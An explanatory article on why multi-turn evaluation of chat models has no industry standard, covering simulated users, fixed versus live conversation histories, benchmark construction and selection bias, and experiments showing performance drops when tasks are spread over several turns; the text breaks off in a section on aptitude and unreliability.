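# Multi-turn evaluation of chat models and why it has no industry standard

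## What changes when a test has more than one turn

A chat model is a language model that replies to a user's messages. The simplest way to compare chat models is a single-turn evaluation, which gives each model the same list of prompts and grades its single reply to each one. A multi-turn evaluation grades one or more replies that depend on earlier messages in a conversation. Research groups have built many multi-turn evaluations since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but developers haven't agreed on how to run them, and readers often can't soundly compare one company's score with another's.

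*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a collection of multi-turn test conversations, includes one in which a user needs a restaurant in downtown Chicago for that evening. The user is taking a girlfriend to dinner and says that they both love Italian food and that she has nut allergies. The model suggests some places. The user thanks it and then asks for dessert recipes, with all the ingredients listed, to make for her at home. The last reply passes only if none of the recipes contains nuts.

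Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy while talking about a restaurant, then later asks for desserts to bake. A grader who reads only the last message and the reply has no grounds for marking an almond cake wrong. Adding the allergy to the prompt doesn't fix the test, because a request for nut-free desserts mainly checks whether the model can tell which ingredients contain nuts. The conversation also requires the model to connect the earlier remark with the later request. A case in *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for the memory systems of AI agents, shows the difference between these two abilities. A model with a user's tree-nut allergy in its input warned that classic French macarons contain almond flour and offered nut-free substitutes. A system that had to retrieve the allergy from stored memory answered the naive form of the query correctly but failed to apply the allergy when the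 request was indirect. One case gives no failure rate, but *TurnWise* (2026) provides related evidence on a larger scale. It compares models' replies in conversations with their replies to equivalent single prompts and concludes that multi-turn ability is a distinct dimension of performance.

### Terms

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, though usage varies. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues refer to a "final user turn" that has no reply yet, and other researchers count each message as a turn, so a ten-turn conversation in one paper can be twice as long as in another. The history is all the messages before a given reply.

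A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a method of scoring them. Running one requires many further decisions, which together make up the protocol. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". For a conversation, the protocol covers the tasks, the user, the history, the model's settings, the grader and the score. Two laboratories can therefore use the same benchmark under different protocols. For example, one may allow the model more reasoning before it replies.

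The harness is the software that runs a model through a benchmark and records the results. The grader assigns the score, and can be a program, a person or another language model. In the allergy case, a language model can grade by answering one yes-or-no question about the recipes. A user simulator is a language model instructed to play the user. Evaluators need a simulator or a real person whenever the next user message must respond to what the tested model just wrote.

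### What would count as a standard

A standard here means a protocol that competing developers follow closely enough for a reader to compare their scores. It can arise by custom, when developers report the same test, run in the same way, because customers and rivals expect it. It can also come from a formal body. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, requires a standard to be a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body".

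Multi-turn chat evaluation has no industry standard. Formal work is at an early stage even for automated benchmarks in general. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on a draft of voluntary practices in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Multi-turn tests are harder to standardize because each added turn brings choices that have no neutral default, such as who plays the user, whose earlier replies appear in the history and which replies count toward the score. Nobody has had both a reason to fix those choices for everyone and the authority to do so.

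### The difference in symbols

Let x be a prompt, a a reply, M(a | x) the probability that model M produces a when it receives x, and s(x, a) the grade. The single-turn score is

score(M) = the average of s(x, a), with x taken from the benchmark's list and a drawn from M(a | x).

Once the evaluator has settled the prompts, the settings and the grader, the score depends on M alone.

For a conversation of T turns, let u₁, u₂, …, u_T be the user's messages and a₁, a₂, …, a_T the replies. Write h_t for everything said before turn t, so that h₁ is empty. The user needs a probability too: U(u_t | h_t) is the chance that this user, after this much conversation, sends the message u_t. The probability of the whole conversation is then

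P(conversation) = U(u₁ | h₁) × M(a₁ | h₁, u₁) × U(u₂ | h₂) × M(a₂ | h₂, u₂) × … × U(u_T | h_T) × M(a_T | h_T, u_T).

A multi-turn score is an average over conversations drawn from this product, so it depends on both M and U. Changing the user can even reverse a ranking of models. In an invented example, model A produces a question about dietary needs in 80% of conversations, and avoids nuts in 80% of those where the allergy has come up. Model B produces the question in only 10% of conversations, but avoids nuts in 95% of those where the allergy has come up. Any recipe written before the allergy comes up contains nuts.

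| | User who volunteers the allergy | User who mentions it only if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% |
| Model B | 95% | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% |

Both kinds of user exist, so neither column alone is the true score. An evaluator who wants a single number has to decide how common each kind is.

Specifying the simulated user, U, also requires several decisions. *SimulatorArena* (2025) models the user's next message as depending on what the user knows, the user's writing style, and the conversation history, and someone has to specify the first two. Real people bring their own knowledge and habits. In the user study behind *ChatBench* (2025), including people's interactions with the models significantly changed the conclusions drawn from testing the AI alone.

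*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how far an inaccurate simulated user can distort a result. The paper is about training, but the limit holds for any fixed model, so it also applies to testing. Let δ be the gap between the real and the simulated user at each turn, measured by summing the absolute differences between their probabilities for the next message and averaging over histories. If each turn earns a reward between 0 and 1, the total reward over H turns can differ between the two users by at most δ × H(H + 1)/2. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 for one turn, 1.5 for five and 5.5 for ten, or 10%, 30% and 55% of the largest possible total. Early mismatches matter most because they alter every history that follows. Actual distortions may be far smaller, but because the limit grows faster than the number of turns,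 a simulator good enough for a two-turn test may be inadequate for a ten-turn one.

An evaluator can remove the user from the formula by writing the earlier turns in advance and showing them unchanged to every model. Only the last reply then varies, so every factor drops out except M(a_T | h_T, u_T). Formally, this is a single-turn test with a transcript in place of the prompt. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this static evaluation and contrasts it with interactive evaluation, where the model's reply affects what the user says next.

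A fixed history gives every model identical input, which makes scores easy to reproduce. However, the tested model did not write the earlier replies. A model that would have repeated the user's allergy in its first reply, making it easier to take into account later, gets no benefit from that habit. A live history instead contains the model's own replies.

A model's earlier replies affect its later ones. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check whether the shorter history explained the gain, they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply in a subset of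 264 conversations. Scores in that subset rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared once, so the content of the earlier replies, rather than their length, was doing some harm. The overall average gain is small, however, and comes from five models on six kinds of task.

Some evaluators compromise by scripting the user's messages and letting the model write all the replies, but a scripted message may not fit the reply before it. In the allergy conversation, the user calls something in the model's previous reply a great idea and promises to mention it when phoning the restaurant, then asks for desserts. If the tested model had given no such advice, the scripted line would make no sense.

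General guidance on evaluation does not settle whether to use a fixed history or a live one. The International Network asks for protocols that allow comparison between models and resemble real use as far as is practical. A fixed history makes models easier to compare, but a live one is closer to real use. In the Network's view, how strictly to standardise output generation depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

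### Long inputs and agents without users

A test can be long without being multi-turn. Long-context tests measure whether a model can use a very long input, typically a novel or a large pile of documents. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a Stanford leaderboard, uses inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the conversations in MultiChallenge, a multi-turn test, average about 1,230 words.

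OpenAI-MRCR, one of the Stanford tasks, is a borderline case. Its input is a long synthetic chat in which the user makes the same request several times, for example for a poem about tapirs. In the last message, the user asks the model to reproduce one of the earlier replies, such as the second tapir poem, with a random string in front, and a program compares the result with the original text. The task fits the definition of a multi-turn evaluation because the reply depends on earlier turns. But it belongs more naturally with the long-context tests, since the last message states exactly what to look up, whereas nothing in the last message of the allergy conversation refers to the allergy. Mai and Attia class the task as retrieval and acknowledge that their leaderboard contains no realistic user conversations.

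An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Developers often call each step a turn. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, which gives an agent a reported problem from a Python project and runs the project's tests on the result. The agent may take dozens of steps, but no user takes part. In the formula, a program's output replaces U. An evaluator can distribute that program with the benchmark but cannot distribute a user.

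τ-bench lies on the border. One model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, while the tested model talks to that customer and uses tools to deal with the request. Because a user is present, everything said above about U applies. But a low score may come from a mishandled tool as easily as from a mishandled conversation, and it is weaker evidence about chat for that reason.

### Episodic and underspecified conversations

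Tests that do have a user differ in the kind of conversation they use. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) calls a conversation episodic if its turns are related but an evaluator can grade each one as a separate task. A user might ask for a product description, then for a French translation, then for a shorter version. In an underspecified conversation, the user reveals the task's requirements over several turns. One of the paper's examples, made by splitting up a maths problem, opens with the user asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later turns, the user says how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

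Laban and Hayashi found that most earlier multi-turn benchmarks were episodic, and they argue that such benchmarks overestimate how well models handle conversation, because incomplete requests are common in real chat logs. This is a good reason to test underspecified conversations, but a weaker reason to drop episodic ones. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists five patterns in how users give instructions over a conversation. In some, the user starts with a vague request that the model needs to clarify, while in others the user starts with a complete request and later extends or revises it. The allergy conversation has features of both episodic and underspecified conversations, because restaurants and desserts are separate requests but the dessert request omits a requirement that the user stated earlier.

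The two kinds also require different decisions from the evaluator. An episodic test yields a grade for each turn, and the evaluator must decide how to combine them. In an underspecified conversation, the model might reply to the opening message with a question, a guess or a provisional answer, so the evaluator must decide when an answer counts. Laban and Hayashi end the conversation as soon as the model gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal. Suppose a model gives the right answer at turn three but would replace it with a wrong one at turn five. It succeeds under their rule but would fail under one that grades only the reply at turn five.

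## How existing multi-turn benchmarks build their conversations

Builders decide many of these questions when they write a benchmark's conversations, and their choices differ widely across six well-known benchmarks. MT-Bench (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) has 80 questions with one follow-up each. In their survey, Li and colleagues criticize it for being small and stopping at two turns. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) has longer conversations than MT-Bench, and *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has many more of them, sorted by the ability they test. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2024) uses conversations whose instructions a program can check. MultiChallenge, the source of the nut-allergy conversation, targets failures that were still common in leading models of 2024. LoCoMo, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*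 (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024), tests memory across many separate chat sessions.

| Benchmark | Size | Length | Source of the user's messages | History | Replies graded | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations | 2 turns | People | Live | Both | General helpfulness, including a follow-up |
| MT-Eval | 168 conversations | 7 turns on average | Existing datasets and GPT-4, with human revision | Live | All | Recalling, refining and following up |
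| MT-Bench-101 | 1,388 conversations | 3 turns on average | GPT-4, with human screening | Fixed | All, but only the lowest grade counts | 13 conversational abilities |
| Multi-IF | 4,501 conversations | 3 turns | An older single-turn test plus additions by Llama 3.1 405B, with human checks | Live | All | Obeying checkable instructions in eight languages |
| MultiChallenge | 273 conversations | 5 turns on average, 10 at most | Language-model agents, with human editing | Fixed | Last only | Keeping instructions, using remembered facts, revising documents, staying consistent |
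| LoCoMo | 1,986 questions on about 10 conversations | Hundreds of turns in up to 35 sessions | Language-model agents, with human editing | Fixed | Answers to questions about the conversation | Long-term memory |

Kwan and colleagues found four common patterns in real chat logs. In recollection, the user sets a rule or a list of labels at the start and the model has to keep applying it. In expansion, the user requests different things on one topic. In refinement, the user adds a constraint with each turn, and in follow-up, the user asks about something in the model's last reply. Bai and colleagues derived 13 tasks from real logs and a scheme from educational psychology. Separate tasks test whether the model can tell what "it" refers to, whether it drops the old topic when the user changes the subject, and whether it asks for clarification when a request is vague. Multi-IF has a simpler user,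 who opens with a complete request and then adds rules, for example that the whole reply must be in capital letters.

Language models did much of the drafting for every benchmark in the table except MT-Bench, and people then filtered the drafts with varying strictness. For MT-Bench-101, GPT-4 produced more than 1,000 candidate conversations for each of the 13 tasks. Five annotators read each conversation, and it was kept only if all five judged it to be of high quality, which left at most about one in ten. For LoCoMo, Maharana and colleagues gave each of two agents a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events, then had them chat with each other. The tested model answers questions about the chat afterwards but takes no part in it.

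The lengths in the table are hard to compare. A LoCoMo conversation averages 300 turns and 9,000 tokens according to the project's own page, or about 30 tokens a turn, while a MultiChallenge conversation has nearly 250 words a turn. LoCoMo's conversations therefore have sixty times as many turns but only five or six times as much text. Extra turns alone also don't make a test harder. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues saw no trend in MultiChallenge scores as conversations got longer. Kwan and colleagues found that the position of the extra turns mattered more than their number. They inserted six unrelated turns from real chats into refinement conversations, in which the user supplies a document and then makes requests about it. When the unrelated turns came between the document and the requests, the score of Qwen-chat-14B fell from 6.30 to 5.17 out of 10. When they came before the document, it fell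 only to 6.18. GPT-4 was largely unaffected in both cases. Some newer work doesn't set a length in advance. *One Battle After Another*, by Jia, Shen and colleagues, ends a conversation only when a simulated user's patience runs out.

Papers disagree about the size of LoCoMo. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes 50 conversations with roughly 200 questions each, which would make about 10,000 questions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) gives the total as 1,986, about what ten conversations would yield. Both papers leave out the adversarial questions, which have no answer in the conversation. *LycheeMemory V2* keeps 1,540 questions, so its LoCoMo score ignores more than a fifth of the benchmark. Maharana and colleagues found that the adversarial questions were difficult for models reading the whole conversation because those models often hallucinated. Without these questions, a system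 loses no points for inventing an answer when it doesn't have one.

The choice of turns to grade can also change how models rank. On the first turn of Multi-IF, averaged over eight languages, Qwen-2.5 72B scored 0.837 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.817. By the third turn, Qwen had dropped to 0.609 and Claude to 0.634. Scores fall partly because instructions accumulate over the conversation, and half of each turn's score depends on the share of conversations in which the model has followed all of them so far. Qwen's score fell further than Claude's even though both models were given the same instructions.

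### How MultiChallenge selected its conversations

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if several current models failed it, and that rule affects what a MultiChallenge score means.

The process began with three language-model agents. A planner received a topic, a persona for the user and a description of one kind of failure, and wrote a plan for the conversation. A second agent played the user and tried to cause that failure. A third played the assistant. The system picked this third agent at random for each conversation from six leading models of the time: o1-preview, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B. As the conversation went on, the planner checked whether the assistant had failed. If it had, the system saved the conversation for people to edit. If not, the planner revised its plan and the conversation continued. The system discarded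 conversations that reached the turn limit without a failure.

Trained annotators then edited or rejected each draft. A conversation had to fit its category, read naturally and make at least three of the six models fail for fair reasons. It also had to pass two more layers of review. Editing a draft took 73.6 minutes on average, compared with 154.4 minutes to write a conversation from scratch. The finished set has 113 conversations that depend on facts about the user, like the allergy example, and 69 that depend on an instruction in the first message. Another 50 test whether the model stays consistent with its earlier replies, and 41 involve going back and forth between versions of a document.

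Under the three-of-six rule, no more than three of the six models can pass any conversation, so their average score on those replies cannot exceed 50%. The human-graded scores in the paper average about 23%, which is low enough to show that the conversations were harder for these models than the rule required. But the paper also cites every frontier model scoring under 50% as evidence of difficulty, and that result is partly due to the rule.

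The rule also biases the test against the six models on the panel. Suppose seven equally good models, including the six on the panel, would each pass 60% of the candidate conversations. Suppose also that their failures are unrelated and that each model fails the same conversations every time. The rule then keeps about 46% of the candidates. The panel models pass only 42% of those on average, because the builders chose conversations that panel models fail. The seventh model still passes 60%, so it leads by 18 points even though it is no better. In practice, some conversations are hard for every model, so failures overlap and the distortion is smaller than in this example.

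Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is "inevitably biased against" the six models. But they say that all the open-source models they tested later still trailed the best closed ones, and that comparisons among future models and existing open-source ones remain fair.

The two leaders' advantage over open models holds despite the selection bias. Under automatic grading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.8% and o1-preview 35.7%, while the best open model from outside the panel, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 23.2%. Since the selection worked against the leaders, a neutral test would probably have shown a wider gap. This argument doesn't apply where a model from outside the panel scored higher than one on it. Llama 3.3 70B beat the four panel models besides the leaders, and Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored 16.9% against 16.5% for Llama 3.1 405B. Few people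 would conclude that the small model is better at conversation. Its lead may be due to selection or to chance, because its average comes largely from one category with 41 conversations.

Comparisons among later models are safer, but the reply also covers successors to the six models, which may share their predecessors' weaknesses. If GPT-4o's failures partly reflect how OpenAI trains its models, a benchmark full of those failures will also put the next OpenAI model at some disadvantage, though the paper doesn't test this.

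### What a fixed history measures

With a fixed history, the evaluator starts from a complete transcript. To test turn three, the harness sends the model the first two turns as written and the third user message, and the grader scores the reply. If the test continues, the harness replaces that reply with the transcript's version before sending the fourth message. MT-Bench-101 tests every turn this way, while MultiChallenge tests only the last.

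Bai and colleagues argue that prewritten replies keep the dialogue coherent and that the comparison is fair because every model responds to the same conversation. A fixed history also lets the builders include situations that may never arise in a live conversation. In one of their tasks, the user rightly objects to a wrong reply in the transcript, and the model should correct it. In a companion task, the user wrongly objects to a correct reply, and the model should stand by it. A live version of the correction task could only use cases where the tested model made a mistake, so the best models would produce the fewest cases.

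The drawback is that the tested model usually didn't write the earlier replies. In one MultiChallenge conversation, the assistant explains how to set up an e-reader and lists registering the device as the step after connecting to Wi-Fi. Later the user says that the Wi-Fi works and only choosing a book remains. The tested model passes if it points out that registration comes next. This category is called self-coherence, but the tested model didn't give those instructions unless the system happened to draw it for that conversation. The test measures whether a model respects the transcript, which is slightly different from whether it would contradict its own advice. A model that would have left registration off the list has to defend a step it never recommended. The 50 self-coherence conversations and the 41 about document versions depend directly on text that another assistant wrote, and together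 they make up a third of the benchmark.

### What a live history measures

A live history starts empty. The model replies to the first message, and the harness stores that reply and sends it back to the model with the second message.

Suppose four friends rent a cabin for three nights at $180 a night. The user asks for the total, then asks what each person owes after adding a $60 cleaning fee. The right answers are $540 and $150. The tested model gets the first question wrong, answering $480.

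| | Fixed history | Live history |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the history before the second question | $540 | $480 |
| Second reply | ($540 + $60) / 4 = $150 | ($480 + $60) / 4 = $135 |
| Result if only the last reply counts | Pass | Fail |
| Results if both replies count | Fail, pass | Fail, fail |

The model does the second calculation correctly in both columns. With a fixed history, the transcript contains the correct first answer in place of the model's wrong one, so the second answer is correct too. The score then misses the mistake if the benchmark grades only the last reply, and counts one wrong answer if it grades both. A real user would have received two wrong numbers, because the second calculation would have used the first wrong answer.

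A live history can also reward a model that notices its own error. Let p be the chance that a reply is right when everything before it is right, and q the chance that it is right when the previous reply was wrong. A fixed history with correct replies measures only p. In a live conversation of two turns, the second reply is right with probability

p × p + (1 − p) × q.

A model with p = 0.90 and q = 0.10 gets 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A model with p = 0.86 and q = 0.70 gets 0.74 + 0.10 = 0.84. The first model scores higher with a fixed history, but the second scores higher with a live history because it recovers from most of its mistakes.

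Multi-IF (He et al.) measured something close to q. It counted how often a model obeyed an instruction that it had missed a turn earlier. The rate was about 25% for o1-preview and o1-mini, higher than for the other models. It also counted how often a model broke an instruction that it had previously followed. Both measurements need the model's own earlier replies.

With a live history, models no longer take the same test, because each has a different input after its first reply. A low score on turn five may reflect a hard fifth question or a mistake the model made on turn two. Running each conversation several times doesn't remove the problem, since a model that tends to start badly will do so repeatedly.

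MT-Bench, MT-Eval and Multi-IF combine scripted user messages with live replies from the tested model. This keeps the user's side of the test constant, but a message may no longer fit what came before it. Multi-IF largely avoids this problem by keeping its messages generic, such as a demand for capital letters, which makes sense after almost any reply. Llama 3.1 405B wrote each new message from the earlier user messages without seeing any replies, so the user never reacts to what the model says. MT-Eval's follow-up conversations are more natural, but they depend more on what the model said. For example, a request for more about a person in the previous reply works only if the tested model mentioned that person.

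A scripted message can also leak the answer. In the cabin example, if the model had got the total wrong and the user's second message began by agreeing that $540 sounded reasonable, that message would reveal the correct total. τ-bench avoids this by using a simulated customer, which creates different problems.

### An early test in question answering

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021), from a Princeton group, compared these ways of building a history against conversations between models and real people. It studied conversational question answering, in which a user asks a series of questions about a passage and the system finds the answers in it. The test data, QuAC, came from pairs of people in which one asked questions without seeing the passage and the other answered from it. The usual evaluation put the human answers in the history, even when the tested system had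 answered differently.

"Ditch the Gold Standard" tested four systems, BERT, GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD, on 100 passages. Crowdworkers asked each system 8 to 12 questions per conversation, then checked its answers against the passage. Two more people checked each answer, and the majority decided whether it was correct. This produced 1,446 conversations with 15,059 questions. The automatic tests used F1, which measures how many words a system's answer shares with the reference answer, rather than whether people judged it correct, so only the ranking of the systems can be compared with the human results.

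| System | Scripted questions, fixed history (F1) | Scripted questions, live history (F1) | Real questioners (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

GraphFlow ranked above BERT with the fixed history, but below it in real conversations and with scripted questions and a live history. ExCorD also had a clear lead over HAM with the fixed history, but human questioners found almost no difference between them.

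Using live history made some of the scripted questions invalid. In 100 conversations with ExCorD, the system's own answers invalidated 23% of them. One conversation opens with a question about the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb. The human answerer had named the song, so the next scripted question is "How did it fare?" ExCorD had replied that it could not answer, so "it" referred to nothing. Unresolved references like this made up 44% of the invalid questions. Another 39% clashed with the flow of the conversation, and for the remaining 17% the altered history changed the correct answer.

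Li and colleagues tried to repair the broken references automatically. Their program checked whether each pronoun or phrase referred to the same thing given the human answers as it did given the system's own, and replaced it with the name if it didn't. The program found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. Repairing the questions generally improved agreement with the human evaluation about which of two systems did better on a given passage, but agreement stayed below 70% of passages for every pair of systems.

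The human evaluation has a weakness of its own, because people asked the four systems different kinds of question. With BERT, 34.6% of the questions had no answer in the passage. With GraphFlow the figure was 20.6%, apparently because GraphFlow seldom declined to answer, and an answer of any sort gives the questioner something to follow up. BERT handled 95.2% of its unanswerable questions correctly and 75.9% of the answerable ones. GraphFlow managed 72.5% and 83.2%. Weighting these by how often each kind came up recovers the overall results:

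BERT: 0.346 × 95.2 + 0.654 × 75.9 = 82.6

GraphFlow: 0.206 × 72.5 + 0.794 × 83.2 = 81.0

If BERT had received the same share of unanswerable questions as GraphFlow, and had kept its own accuracy on each kind of question, its overall accuracy would have been 0.206 × 95.2 + 0.794 × 75.9 = 79.9%, below GraphFlow's. So BERT's lead among real questioners came from the mix of questions it prompted. Counting that mix is defensible, since BERT's users really would have those conversations. But a conversation is not obviously better when the user keeps hearing that there is no answer and falls back on asking what else is interesting.

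The reversal under scripted questions has a different cause, because both systems received the same questions. GraphFlow's score fell by 15 points when its own answers replaced the human ones, and BERT's fell by 9. Much of GraphFlow's loss came from unanswerable questions. It recognised 59% of them with the human answers in its history and 33% with its own. The scripted questions and the human evaluation therefore both give reason not to trust a fixed history for rankings. But this evidence comes from four systems that copied answers out of a passage, which is very different from what a chat model does.

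### The same comparison with chat models

Kwan and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on five chat models from 2023. They tested each model on MT-Eval conversations twice, once with its own earlier replies and once with replies that GPT-4 wrote and people verified. Scores are out of 10.

| Model | Recollection, live | Recollection, fixed | Refinement, live | Refinement, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
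| GPT-4 | 9.71 | 9.89 | 7.85 | 7.86 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 5.25 | 7.29 | 6.58 | 7.38 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.64 | 7.32 | 6.37 | 7.15 |
| Qwen-chat-14B | 4.43 | 7.00 | 6.11 | 6.95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.21 | 7.11 | 6.77 | 7.17 |

The fixed history raised every score and removed most of the differences among the models below GPT-4. On recollection, the four weaker models' scores spanned two points with a live history and a third of a point with a fixed one, too little to rank them by. On refinement, Mixtral scored higher than Mistral with a live history but lower with a fixed one. In expansion conversations, which the table leaves out, no score moved by more than 0.17 and the order stayed the same. Each turn in those conversations is a separate task on a shared document, so an earlier reply has little effect on a later one. The choice between fixed and live histories seems to matter least in episodic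 conversations like these.

Kwan and colleagues suggest that the scores are higher because good earlier replies stop errors from spreading and serve as examples of what the user wants. A second experiment shows that examples in the history can strongly affect the models' answers. The models sorted documents into categories, with other documents already categorized in the history. Vicuna-13B sorted 81% of documents correctly when the categories in the history were correct, but 45% when they were random, and 28% by the tenth turn of random categories. GPT-4 dropped too, from 98% to 82% at the tenth turn.

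Bai and colleagues saw the same two effects when they ran one small model, ChatGLM3-6B, on two of their 13 tasks. Its scores rose from turn to turn with the fixed history and gradually declined with its own replies. They call the rise illusory because the model was picking up the pattern of the replies in the fixed history. This is one of their reasons for counting only the lowest grade in each conversation. They still kept the fixed history because using the model's own replies made the dialogues less coherent.

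These models are old and mostly small. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so a live history carries fewer forward. The 2026 experiment that replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged" found only a small average gain, but that is a weaker intervention because it removes a model's errors without replacing them with good examples.

GPT-4's scores hardly changed between the two histories, which Kwan and colleagues take as a sign that it makes few errors. But GPT-4 also wrote the fixed replies, so the two histories were probably much alike for this model. The same doubt applies to MT-Bench-101, where GPT-4 wrote the conversations, graded the replies and came first, with 8.86 out of 10. Bai and colleagues checked for grader bias by substituting Qwen-72B, and the rankings were consistent. That check doesn't test whether GPT-4 benefited from continuing conversations written in its own style. Rerunning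 the benchmark with replies from another source would show how much this matters, and *TurnWise* includes a related test with weaker histories.

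## Giving models the same task in one turn and in several

A model may score 60% on a multi-turn benchmark because it is poor at conversation, because it is weak in general, or because the tasks are too hard for it in any form. Comparing early turns with later ones doesn't show which explanation is right, because users usually ask for different things as a conversation goes on. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use tools while talking with a user, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The follow-ups were different requests, and the grader couldn't see tool results from earlier turns, so it may have marked down replies that correctly reused them. *ToolTurns* therefore doesn't attribute the decline to the conversation itself.

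A matched test gives a model the same task in a single message and over several turns. If the model fails both versions, the task is too hard for it. If it usually solves the single-message version but often fails the multi-turn one, something about the conversation is causing the failures. Laban and Hayashi published the best-known test of this kind in May 2025, and ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, later named their paper one of its outstanding papers.

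### Splitting a task into shards

The snowball problem described earlier comes from GSM8K, a collection of elementary maths problems. In its original form, Jay can build 20 snowballs in an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

Laban and Hayashi split the problem into five pieces, which they call shards: the opening question, the fight with Jay's sister, the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will answer three hours. When the user then mentions the melting, the model has to drop that answer and start again. If it only adds the time needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in those three hours, which is 1.2 hours, it will answer 4.2 hours. That is wrong because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

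The same shards can reach the model in several ways, and the experiment compares five conditions.

| Condition | What the user sends | Turns for the snowball problem |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original problem | 1 |
| CONCAT | All five shards as a bulleted list | 1 |
| SHARDED | At most one new shard per message | 5 |
| RECAP | As SHARDED, then a last message restating every shard | 6 |
| SNOWBALL | One new shard per message, plus all the earlier ones again | 5 |

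Comparing FULL with CONCAT shows how much the rewording lowers performance, since both give the model everything at once. Comparing CONCAT with SHARDED shows how much spreading the same words over several turns lowers it. RECAP and SNOWBALL test whether reminders help.

GPT-4o proposed the shards, and two of the researchers reviewed every set. They kept an instruction only if CONCAT scored at least 80% as well as FULL over ten trial runs, and if it met the same threshold with the shards after the first in random order. This check removes instructions that lost information when they were split, but it also means that a high CONCAT score in the final results is partly due to the selection. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applies the five conditions to question answering with retrieved documents, uses the same 80% threshold.

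In SHARDED, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It can see all the shards and picks the next one to suit the conversation, so a model that asks how fast Jay works should get the rate next. With separate prompts, GPT-4o-mini also checks whether each reply contains an answer and extracts it for grading. The researchers read a sample of conversations and found that errors by these components hurt the tested model in less than 2% of them.

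### How far scores fell in 2025

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six tasks. They ran every instruction ten times in each of the three main conditions, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000. Four tasks are pass-or-fail: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools ("actions") and elementary maths. The other two, captions for tables and summaries of about twenty documents, receive scores from 0 to 100.

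| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Fall from FULL to SHARDED, in points | The same fall, relative to FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 | 27.1 | 31% |
| Database | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 | 51.3 | 55% |
| Actions | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 | 31.1 | 32% |
| Table captions | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 51% |
| Maths | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 28% |
| Summary | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 56% |

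Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording explains little of the loss. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. In the other, Cohere's Command A rose by 0.2 points on table captions. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. On one task, actions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3, which put it below the small Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 82.9 to 45.5.

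The paper's introduction also describes a 25-point drop, from 90% to 65%. This is an absolute loss, equal to a relative fall of 28%. The 39% figure is an average of relative falls, so it gives extra weight to tasks where scores started low. GPT-4o's loss on summaries, for instance, is its smallest in points but its largest in relative terms. The 90% and 65% also don't match the published results. Averaging each model's task scores, and then averaging over models, gives about 67 for FULL and 40 for SHARDED. The 25 points are therefore close to the typical loss in points, but a starting score of 90% is typical only of the stronger models on the pass-or-fail tasks. The 39% is the figure to quote, as long as it is described as a relative fall.

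### Aptitude and unreliability

Because they ran each instruction ten times, Laban and Hayashi could also ask whether the models had stopped being able to do the tasks or had become erratic. For the ten scores on one instruction, they calculated

mean = the sum of the scores / 10

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

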